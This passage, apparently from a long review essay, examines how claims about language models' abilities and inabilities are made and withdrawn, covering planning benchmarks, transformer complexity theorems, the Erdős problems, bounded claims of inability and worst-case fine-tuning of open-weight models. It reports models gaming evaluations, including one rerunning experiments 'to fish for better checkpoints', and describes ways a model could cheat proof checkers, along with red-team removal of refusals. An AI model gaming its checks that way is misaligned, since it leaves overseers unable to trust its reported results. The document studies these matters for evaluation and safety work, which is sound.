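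The critics proposed letting a language model suggest plans and having a separate program check them. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) did this with o1 in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, which improved its results and guaranteed that any plan the combined system accepted was correct. GPT-5.4's rise to 100% in La Malfa and colleagues' tests also supports combining a language model with other software, since the model translated each problem into a formal language and planning software found the solution. Language models alone still don't guarantee correct plans, but that doesn't mean they cannot plan, because people also make plans without guarantees.

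Some limits on ability still remain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of 45 tasks about planetary rovers, while one conventional planner solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues asked for any valid plan, and they say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one. On *DisasterBench* (2026), which tests plans that must use software tools in the correct format, the best results were 73% for a Gemini model and 66% for GPT-5.4. These results support claims about particular models and tasks, but they don't show an obstacle that every language model must face.

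### A theorem about answering in one pass

A language model spends the same amount of time on each token however hard the question is, and Kambhampati and colleagues argued that such a system can't be doing principled reasoning by itself. Mathematicians have proved a related but narrower result.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks with a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the input tokens in parallel, then passes its results to the next. If a model has to answer immediately, it makes one pass through these layers, so the number of steps it can take in sequence doesn't grow with the length of the question.

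Suppose someone shuffles five cups through a long list of swaps, and the model must output the final position of one cup. Following the swaps one at a time takes as many steps as there are swaps. A faster way is to combine the swaps in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so on. This handles 1,000 swaps in ten rounds, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But each doubling of the list adds another round, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the model has layers.

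Researchers compare transformers with circuits made of logic gates that compute "and", "or", "not" and majority votes. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve when their depth is fixed and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. They have proved that a transformer with limited numerical precision that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. This holds for any weights, so better training can't remove this limit.

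The theorem shows that the cup problem is too hard only if the problem lies outside TC⁰, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the input length. If it did, the cup problem would be in TC⁰ too.

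In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied what changes when the model can write intermediate tokens before it answers.

| Intermediate tokens allowed for an input of n tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Also problems like the cups, which need a fixed amount of memory |
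| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) slightly tightened Merrill and Sabharwal's limit for log n tokens. The last two rows also assume small changes to the standard transformer design.

In the cup problem, the model can write down the cup's position after each swap, so each new token requires only one simple step. In the general proof, a transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved, and this text serves as the transformer's memory. To find the symbol at the current tape position, the transformer adds up the past moves, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol written then.

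An early experiment supports the same point. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a model with 6 billion weights that solved 20.6% of a set of grade-school maths problems when it wrote out its working, but only 5.2% when it had to answer directly.

The limit on one-pass answers applies to every transformer of the kind the theory describes, whatever its weights. The result about intermediate tokens shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and Merrill and Sabharwal add that the number of tokens needed may be impractical. This result therefore refutes the claim that no transformer could solve these problems, but does not show that any existing model can.

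The limit is also little help in predicting when a real model will fail, because it concerns inputs of unlimited length. If a model could do one round of the cup shortcut in each layer, 80 layers would be enough for 2⁸⁰ swaps, far more than any prompt could hold. A model's failure after 50 swaps therefore doesn't follow from the theorem, and the model may never have learned the shortcut.

The broader argument from constant time per token fails because a model can spend more time on a harder question by writing more tokens. Kambhampati and colleagues gave the example of deciding whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. No computer program can settle every such question, so the example doesn't show a weakness specific to language models.

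### When a theorem is read too broadly

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, make a more sweeping argument from computing time. They estimate that for an input of N tokens, a model performs roughly N² × d operations to produce the next token, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For example, a Llama model with 3 billion weights always performed about 109 billion operations on a 17-token input, regardless of its content. Some tasks, once they are large enough, require more operations than the model performs. Sikka and Sikka conclude that on such tasks a language model, or an agent built from one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response".

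But the formula gives only the computation needed for one token, and a model can write thousands. Merrill and Sabharwal's result covers the ordinary method of multiplying two matrices, one of Sikka and Sikka's examples, if the model can write enough intermediate steps. An agent can also run a program that does the multiplication.

Sikka and Sikka considered reasoning models but said that "intuitively" they didn't think these would escape the limit. They gave two reasons. The first was that each token still gets the same limited computation, but this overlooks what many tokens can do together. The second was that real models can't write enough tokens for very large tasks. That is true of some tasks, such as listing every possible string of a given length, but as the length grows, the list soon becomes too long for any computer. They also accepted that several models working together could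 do more than a single model.

The headline of a news article by Landymore, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, dropped even these qualifications. It presented a limit on the computation behind a single token as a finding that AI agents cannot do useful work.

Similarly, a proof that language models must make some false statements doesn't show that they will make them often. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) argues that no model can answer every possible question without error, but acknowledges that its result doesn't explain errors on questions within a model's computational abilities. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies with the claim in its title.

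### A forecast about abstract reasoning

Other verdicts on the method were forecasts that no theorem supported. In July 2021 the pseudonymous blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted that larger models would be very useful, but predicted that they would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. Their text would sound more like abstract reasoning, but they would remain weaker at such reasoning than at other things, and "little will come of it".

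The forecast took elicitation into account. nost thought that prompting greatly underestimated what models knew, and used this to question whether larger models were more intelligent. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's 2020 paper, GPT-3 did about as well with prompts as a fine-tuned BERT model about 500 times smaller. Perhaps the small models already had most of these abilities, and the larger ones were mainly better at guessing the task from the prompt. If so, a graph of prompted scores would exaggerate the benefit of size.

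nost saw another possible explanation, that GPT-3 was far more capable than its prompted scores suggested, and wrote that nobody knew which was right. A note added that November withdrew the statement that nobody knew, because a method published in March had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size on a set of language tests. But nost knew of no such results for models as large as GPT-3. By then nost no longer fully endorsed the post.

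Mathematics is a good test of the prediction that language models would achieve little in abstract reasoning, because a proof has to be correct and not just sound like reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs for five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad are hard to reconcile with that prediction. Planning results are also evidence against it, since GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 205.

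These successes don't show that size alone was enough. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement over earlier models probably came from training aimed at reasoning, and nost was writing about what would happen as developers made models larger. So a narrow forecast about the effect of size could still be right, although the broader forecast about what future large language models would be able to do was wrong.

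### How representative is the record?

Famous reversals are a poor guide to how often denials turn out to be false. People enjoy retelling a confident prediction that failed, but have little reason to repeat one that nobody has disproved. Suppose critics make 1,000 denials, of which 300 later prove false. If people remember 60% of the false ones and 5% of the others, they will remember 180 reversals and 35 denials that still stand. About 84% of the denials they remember will be false, compared with 30% of all denials. These numbers are invented, but the effect would be similar whenever people remember false denials much more often than the others.

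Other biases make reversals look rarer than they are. Researchers don't rerun every failure on newer models, and Bowman's sample shows that they may keep studying old ones for a long time. Some denials that seem to hold would be overturned if anyone retested them. Recent denials have also had less time to be overturned.

A fairer count would start with a list chosen without knowing how the cases turned out, such as every failure reported at one conference. Researchers would then rerun each test, both on the original weights under better conditions and on current models. Bowman sampled ten papers at random but used them to measure the age of the models, not how many of the reported failures later models overcame.

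Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests allow a count of this kind within one field. GPT-3.5 failed all 360 standard tasks. GPT-5 solved 57% of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68%, leaving 115 unsolved. The tasks weren't chosen from remembered examples, and the count includes the unsolved ones. But these are successor reversals, so they don't show that GPT-3.5 could have solved any of the tasks under better conditions. The share of failures reversed may also be higher than in other fields, because a program can check a plan, which makes planning easier to train for than work whose quality is hard to judge.

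## When claims of ability have to be withdrawn

People also have to withdraw some claims that an AI system can do something. More tools or time can't make a true claim of this kind false, but some were never true. The model may have reached the right answers in a way that has little to do with the ability, or people may have misread what it did.

### Success by coincidence

Suppose Kevin, the man who may be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries, labels every vase in a test correctly. He might have memorised the labels from seeing the same vases before. Or he might be sorting the vases by condition, which works in this test because the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Either way, his perfect score doesn't show that he can detect forgeries, and he could easily fail with other vases.

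Harding and Sharadin therefore count a success as evidence of an ability only if it isn't a coincidence. Their test generally requires the output to change with the relevant parts of the input but not with the irrelevant ones. Each prompt below can produce the answer 57, but only the first is a fair test of addition.

| Prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Change "+" to "plus" |
|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | Answer becomes 58 | Answer stays 57 |
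| "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" | Answer stays 57 | Answer stays 57 |
| "Whatever I ask, output a random number between 50 and 60. What is 23 + 34?" | Answer varies at random | Answer varies at random |

The model ignores a relevant change in the second prompt, and its answer to the third varies even when nothing relevant has changed. Testers can also directly check the rival explanation, that the model is only repeating a number, by changing the 57 in the second prompt to 61. If that explanation is right, the answer should change to 61.

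A model can pass this test and still add badly. If its answers were always one too high, they would change with the numbers and not with the wording. Harding and Sharadin would say such a model is trying to add, in a thin sense of "trying", and failing. They suggest testers discard the answers that fail the test and then count how often the rest are correct. If few answers remain, the result is weak evidence.

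The test doesn't suit every task. In translation, almost any change to a sentence changes the correct output, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. It is also unclear how much testers must reword a question to be sure the model isn't recalling it.

### Shortcuts and memorised answers

Harding and Sharadin discuss two studies of models that are now obsolete. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues examined how BERT decided whether one sentence follows from another. BERT scored well on the standard tests, but three simple rules explained most of its success. One was to accept a conclusion if it shared enough words with the premise. This rule fails on "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", which contain the same words although neither follows from the other. When McCoy and colleagues wrote examples where the rules gave the wrong answer, BERT did worse.

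The study undermined the general claim that BERT could judge what follows from what. A narrower claim might still be true, because a shortcut works wherever the misleading cases never come up. Harding and Sharadin allow that Kevin could have the ability to detect forgeries in a job where he only sees vases he has memorised.

The second study, by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues in 2023, found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a public dataset for testing whether a system can tell causes from effects. A high score on that dataset was therefore little evidence that GPT-4 could reason about causes. The memorisation was no evidence that it lacked this ability, since a student who has seen the exam paper may also know the subject. The sensible response is to withdraw the claim that GPT-4 can reason about causes and test it on new examples.

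### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, lists many of them on a website. In October 2025 several people at OpenAI described what GPT-5 had done with these problems, and their claims grew as they spread. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sébastien Bubeck began by praising the model's literature search. He wrote that it had "solved" problem 339 by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke then reported that the model had found ten such problems in all, which were "listed as open".

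Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom's website lists a problem as "open" if he doesn't know of a paper that solves it, which only means that he hasn't seen a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted the post.

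Bubeck's original claim, that GPT-5 had found a forgotten solution, survived, and finding one is useful. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025), a newspaper column, says the model had merely "scraped answers off the internet". That gives it too little credit for finding papers that the website's own curator had missed.

AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that really were open. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and mathematicians improved on the result within weeks. In August OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved three more Erdős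 problems.

However, the problems on the website vary greatly in difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only a simple change to a known technique. So they built a benchmark from 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that Bloom chose for their difficulty and interest.

One of the 68 problems in the benchmark dates from 1931. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection of numbers has a different total. Erdős asked whether the largest number in every such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no fixed fraction works. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from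 a single OpenAI release that month.

Weil's claim is still false because it was about GPT-5, but these later successes show that the withdrawal of a claim about one model is a poor reason to expect later models to fail.

Using open problems prevents a model from copying a complete published solution. Another project, First Proof, uses problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not published. Neither method stops a model from combining known results, which is also how mathematicians solve many problems.

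### Missing failures and missing helpers

A list of successes can mislead even when every success is real. A company could make the same announcement about a model that solves 10 of 20 problems and one that solves 10 of 1,000. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Tao (2026) complains that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help.

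When OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, it also disclosed how many problems it had tried. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of them. That is a remarkable result for research mathematics, but a reader who saw only the manuscripts could overestimate the model's chance of success on another problem.

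Human help is harder to measure. A mathematician who suggests the right technique has done part of the work, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the people behind these announcements were probably skilled mathematicians, and that nobody had published their prompts. Huang and Yang handled this better with Gemini's Olympiad proofs. They disclosed their hints and then succeeded without them.

### Errors in checking

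Scoring errors can also turn a failure into a reported success. To avoid this, Adamczewski and Bloom require proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Even then, a model could cheat by proving a similar but easier statement, redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or adding the conjecture as an assumption. Their checker compares the statement and all its definitions with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof in a separate environment.

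A valid proof may settle less than people think. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project by George Tsoukalas and colleagues in which an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The nine statements covered only seven problems, because some were parts or variants of the same problem. The agent unambiguously resolved four of the seven. One of the others depended on the meaning of "density". The agent settled that question for two meanings, but it remains open for a third.

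OpenAI had to withdraw some of its claims within a day of the October release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI therefore no longer had grounds to say its model had proved those three results. The error doesn't show that the model can't prove them, and it doesn't affect manuscripts that don't use the faulty argument. Because a single mistake can invalidate several manuscripts, as it did here, counting them can overstate the evidence.

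### True claims that mislead

A claim can be true of a demonstration but mislead people who have less money, fewer attempts or a harder task. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes results like the one on unit distances as an "existence proof" that AI can make major contributions to mathematics. Such a result refutes the claim that AI can't make them, but a mathematician can't use it to predict how one attempt at another problem will go.

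In their main test, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of the cheapest success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
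| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra can solve all five problems, but it solved two of them in only one of three attempts. Quoting $47 as the price of solving an open problem would be misleading because it leaves out the cost of failed attempts. The main test cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem.

The 1931 problem shows how much the budget can matter. Astra solved it during the main test, but the researchers had tracked its spending using an older model's prices. The attempt had actually cost $405, so they didn't count it towards the score.

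Cost matters in First Proof's tests too. In October 2026 the project gave five systems ten research problems and 24 hours, with no human input. ProofCouncil, a scaffold that combines several models, solved nine for $1,888 (First Proof, 2026). GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. The two extra solutions cost about $1,850, which a mathematician without a large grant may be unable to pay. Spending more doesn't always help. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000, and all its submissions contained major errors.

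Demonstrations often remove obstacles that people face in real use. AISI's hacking tests, for example, had no security staff watching for intruders. First Proof's problems all had known solutions of at most 12 pages, whereas a mathematician starting on an open problem doesn't know whether a short solution exists. The mathematician also has to find a question worth asking, which none of these tests measures. Even a correct solution may not be ready to publish. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

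Harding and Sharadin recommend choosing test questions that resemble those a model will meet in use. If a company wants a model to judge reviews of romantic comedies, for example, the test should contain many such reviews. A model may score well on film reviews in general and still do poorly on these.

### What to report

Tao offers a template for claims about AI in mathematics: *some* tools, at *some* expense and with *some* human supervision, can do *some* tasks in *some* fields, with *some* success rate and at *some* level of quality. Each "some" is a blank to fill in, and different answers give very different claims. Adamczewski and Bloom fill in most of the blanks in their main result, and also state what the model could have seen beforehand.

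| What to report | Astra's result on the Erdős problems |
|---|---|
| System | A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with a published scaffold |
| Task | Prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures chosen in advance |
| Attempts and budget | One attempt each, up to $300 and 72 hours |
| Human help | None during the attempts |
| Success rate | 2 of 68 |
| Method of checking | Computer-checked proofs in Lean |
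| Earlier access to answers | Nobody had a known proof in August 2026 |

Some readers will also want to rerun the test. Anyone with the expertise can check the unit distance proof, but people outside OpenAI can't find out how often the unreleased model behind it produces such proofs. First Proof tests systems built on publicly available models. It also publishes the problems, solutions, code, logs and referee reports, so other people can look for hidden help or scoring errors and repeat the test (*Third Batch*, 2026).

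## How a claim of inability can be supported

A report of failure needs even more detail than a report of success. The claim "This model cannot do it" covers every prompt, tool and budget anyone might try, and no test can cover them all. A *bounded denial* claims only that specified people with specified access to the system cannot, by any method within a budget of B, get it to do the task at a success rate of p or more.

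Testers still can't try every method that costs less than B. But they can give similar people more than B and see whether they succeed. If those people fail, others with less money will probably fail too.

When someone claims that a system cannot do a task within a budget B, B has to include the time spent finding a method as well as the cost of running it. A prompt that works may take a year to find and cost a cent to run. Once somebody publishes it, everyone else can use it for a cent, so the claim also needs a date.

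### A bounded denial in full

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model can't break into computer networks by itself. A bounded version, with invented details, might read:

*Using methods published by 1 March, no team of up to five security professionals that has only the public interface, and spends at most $50,000 and three months, can get this model to take over our 30-computer test network unaided in 10% or more of 48-hour runs.*

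To support this, the developer hires testers and gives them more than the denial allows its users.

| | Users in the denial | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| People | Up to five | Eight |
| Money | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Time | Three months | Six months |
| Access | Public interface | The weights, with fine-tuning allowed |
| Refusals | The model may refuse to help | Training has removed refusals |

The testers' best setup fails in all 60 of its final runs. By the rule of three, its true success rate is probably below 5%, half the 10% rate in the denial. For setups the testers never thought of, the developer has to rely on the testers having had more money, time and access than the users, which should have given them a better chance of finding one that works.

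A team that reached a 10% success rate within these terms would refute the claim of inability. A 3% rate would be too low to refute it, and success by a thief who fine-tuned stolen weights would fall outside the terms.

### Testers with an advantage over users

Each advantage rules out one explanation for failure. If the testers' version of the model never refuses, refusals can't explain a low score. If the testers give the model a hint about the hardest step and it still fails, that step wasn't the only obstacle. Extra money rules out less than it seems to, because testers can spend all of it on one mistaken idea.

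Users also greatly outnumber testers. Suppose each team of users has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a working method, while the testers have a 1 in 100 chance. The testers will almost certainly fail, but if 5,000 teams try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, and that team can tell the others. The developer's evidence therefore supports the claim "a typical team cannot do this" much better than the claim "no team can do this". To support the second claim, the developer would need to estimate how many teams are likely to try.

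Methods for getting a model to do a task also improve after a developer claims that the model can't do it. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can repeat the tests when someone publishes a better scaffold, and restrict the model if it now succeeds. Once the developer releases the weights, it can't take them back, so its claim has to hold even against methods that nobody has invented yet.

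### Performance against effort

Testers can learn more by recording how the best score changes with effort. Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time after they have spent $1,000 on elicitation, 3% after $10,000 and 5% after $100,000. If each tenfold increase in spending keeps adding two points, the success rate will pass 10% somewhere between $10 million and $100 million. These results would support the claim that a small team with $50,000 could not reach 10%, but not the same claim about a government.

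A curve that levels off seems to be better evidence, because more of the same effort no longer helps, but it has to plot the effort the model actually used. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could work out what a judge rewarded. The judge was another AI model with a hidden marking scheme. An agent could submit a prompt, see how the judge scored the text it produced, and try again, up to a fixed allowance of scores. Most models did better with a larger allowance. Claude Fable 5 did better than all the others with small allowances, but it stopped improving at the largest one, where it did about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6.

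The flat curve could reflect a limit on what Fable 5 can learn about the judge. However, Girit and colleagues also found that the models didn't make full use of their resources unless told to, so the curve may be flat only because the agent stopped trying. In that case, an instruction to continue might raise the score.

If performance levels off under one kind of effort, that is also only weak evidence that it will level off under others. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmitting answers still added 14 points after extra tokens had almost stopped helping. A plateau can also end with more of the same effort, as in the training on sorting-robot puzzles, where the success rate stayed below 1% for hundreds of steps before rising sharply. A plateau is more convincing if it appears under several kinds of effort and continues well beyond the budget stated in the claim of inability.

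### Fine-tuning for the worst case

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Before the release, the company tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could, because anyone would be able to fine-tune the models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the assumed attacker as someone who is good at machine learning, can collect specialist data, and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. This description provides most of what is needed for a claim of inability that is limited to stated conditions.

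The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its abilities in biology and hacking. For biology, they let it browse the web and trained it on specialist questions, including laboratory instructions with errors that another model had inserted. For hacking, they gave it a command line and 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

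The team compared the results with those of o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It also did worse than o3 on every hacking test. Neither model could complete any of five simulated networks without hints.

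Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful examples and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods raised the hacking scores by more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one breaking into a live system would risk being noticed long before then.

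OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. The evidence is strong in one respect, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. It rules out the possibility that removing refusals or doing a moderate amount of specialist training would have revealed a much more dangerous model.

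The evidence from Wallace and colleagues is weaker on scaffolds, because they used simple ones, which they list as a limitation. Most of the hacking failures came from general faults, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too early. A good scaffold can sometimes correct such faults, as GPT-4o's gains on easier hacking challenges suggest. The training data also included no examples of real, previously unknown security flaws. Finally, the conclusion depends on another claim of inability, which OpenAI made about o3, being correct.

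### Removing knowledge from the training data

If a model has never seen some piece of knowledge, we have reason to expect even untried prompts to fail. But developers have to remove enough of the relevant text from the training data. OpenAI cut the text in several of gpt-oss's biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an otherwise similar model trained without that cut.

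In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on filtered text. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well on unrelated subjects as those trained on ordinary text.

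Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard four-option test of hazardous biology knowledge, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had been undone within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, the method that disrupts a model's internal activity. One would expect these results if the knowledge was missing from the filtered models and only hidden in the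 others.

However, this claim of inability was tested with little computing. Each fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 GPU-hours, while OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend at least a million dollars. With enough text and computing, an attacker could presumably teach a filtered model the material left out of its training data.

A model can also use knowledge supplied in its prompt. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning and a supplied summary together. Filtering therefore supports the claim that the weights lack certain facts, but not the claim that a model with a search engine can't answer the questions. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a model may add little to the danger,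 since its user could have read the search results without it.

Filtering training data probably works better for facts than for skills. A developer can remove most papers about a particular virus, but a model can learn much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary code.

### Forecasting rare successes

A model that never gives a harmful answer in 1,000 tests may still give one after release. If it gives one in every ten million requests, a service that handles a billion requests will produce about 100 harmful answers. To support a claim that the model won't give harmful answers at that scale, developers have to estimate probabilities much smaller than their tests can measure directly.

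In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to predict, from a small set of test questions, the highest probability of a harmful output in a much larger set. They first estimate the probability that the model will produce the harmful output for each test question. If the output is a particular piece of text, testers can calculate this from the probabilities of its tokens, even when the text is too unlikely to turn up in a sample. They then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to the maximum in the larger set.

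The method relies on a pattern in these extreme cases. If p is the highest probability among n questions, −ln p falls roughly as a power of n. In the invented example below, −ln p shrinks by 30% each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

| Number of questions | Highest chance of a harmful answer to any one of them (invented) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
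| 10,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 250 |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 questions would almost certainly see nothing harmful. But extrapolating the trend would show that a million questions probably include one that gets a harmful answer once in 250 tries. If −ln p hardly shrank as the number of questions grew, the same calculation would support a claim of inability.

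Jones and colleagues found they could forecast several kinds of behaviour, including help with making dangerous chemicals, for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. The forecasts assume that later questions resemble the test questions. That is reasonable for ordinary customers' questions, but it fails when people search for questions that produce the behaviour and share them.

### Evidence from below the surface

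Testers can also examine the probability a model gives to each possible answer. Gwern did this with GPT-3 in 2020, using the parity problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. GPT-3 had to answer 0 or 1, so guessing would be right half the time. As Gwern added more examples to the prompt, the probabilities of the two answers stayed almost exactly equal, with no sign that GPT-3 was learning from them.

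This is better evidence than a score of 50%. If the examples had moved GPT-3 towards the right answer, to 51%, a tester who saw only the answers would need about 10,000 of them to notice, while the probabilities would show the shift directly. The result therefore makes it unlikely that GPT-3 was slowly learning the rule and needed only a few more examples.

But GPT-3 had to answer immediately, so its flat probabilities are no evidence of how it would have done with a prompt that let it write a running result after each bit.

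Changing a model's internal activity can rule out more than testing its outputs alone. Early in training, Park and colleagues' small image generators couldn't draw small blue circles even when the researchers strengthened the component for "blue". This is good evidence that the models had not yet formed the ability. The researchers knew which component to strengthen because they had designed the task around colour and size. For most abilities of a large language model, nobody knows what to look for, so failing to find an ability may only mean that the testers looked in the wrong place.

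### Two current denials about AI research

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on whether AI can do AI research, since systems that could improve their successors might speed up that progress. Two studies from 2026 concluded that current models can't do important parts of this research by themselves.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

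For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. Those papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

| | Owen and Bye | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol on one question |
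| Tasks | One | Two |
| Budget | 3,000 GPU-hours per model | Six days, $3,000 of model use, and GPU time |
| Internet access | No | Yes |
| Best result | 15% of the human technique's gain | Score of 2 out of 6 ("Reject") |

In Epoch AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods. On a generous reading, the improvement was 35% of the human gain, but it falls to 15% after accounting for how Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 made no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would produce a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If Owen and Bye had not checked for this, they might have reported a success that they later had to withdraw.

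Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the human paper, and tested newer models that had probably seen it in training. None of the models matched the original result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a method based on part of the human one. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that models struggle both to come up with ideas and to carry them out. This is uncertain for the newer models, because the task still asked for a new technique, so a model following instructions had a reason not to copy the paper faithfully.

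Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their tests because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. If the same limits applied in Epoch AI's test, Fable 5's failure there may reflect those limits more than what the underlying model can do.

Epoch AI's test therefore supports a narrow claim of inability: these two models didn't match one particular invention within 3,000 GPU-hours and without the internet or human help. Other inventions may be easier to match, and more computing or a scaffold that enforced careful experiments might help. A fair test of newer models will need a different paper, since they may already know this one. Owen and Bye's broader conclusion, that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", needs more than one example to support it. They also expect rapid progress and plan to repeat the test.

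Kirgis and colleagues offer more evidence about why their agents failed. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty rented computers. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and then wrote papers about negative results. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. An AI reviewer built into the setup never accepted their drafts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

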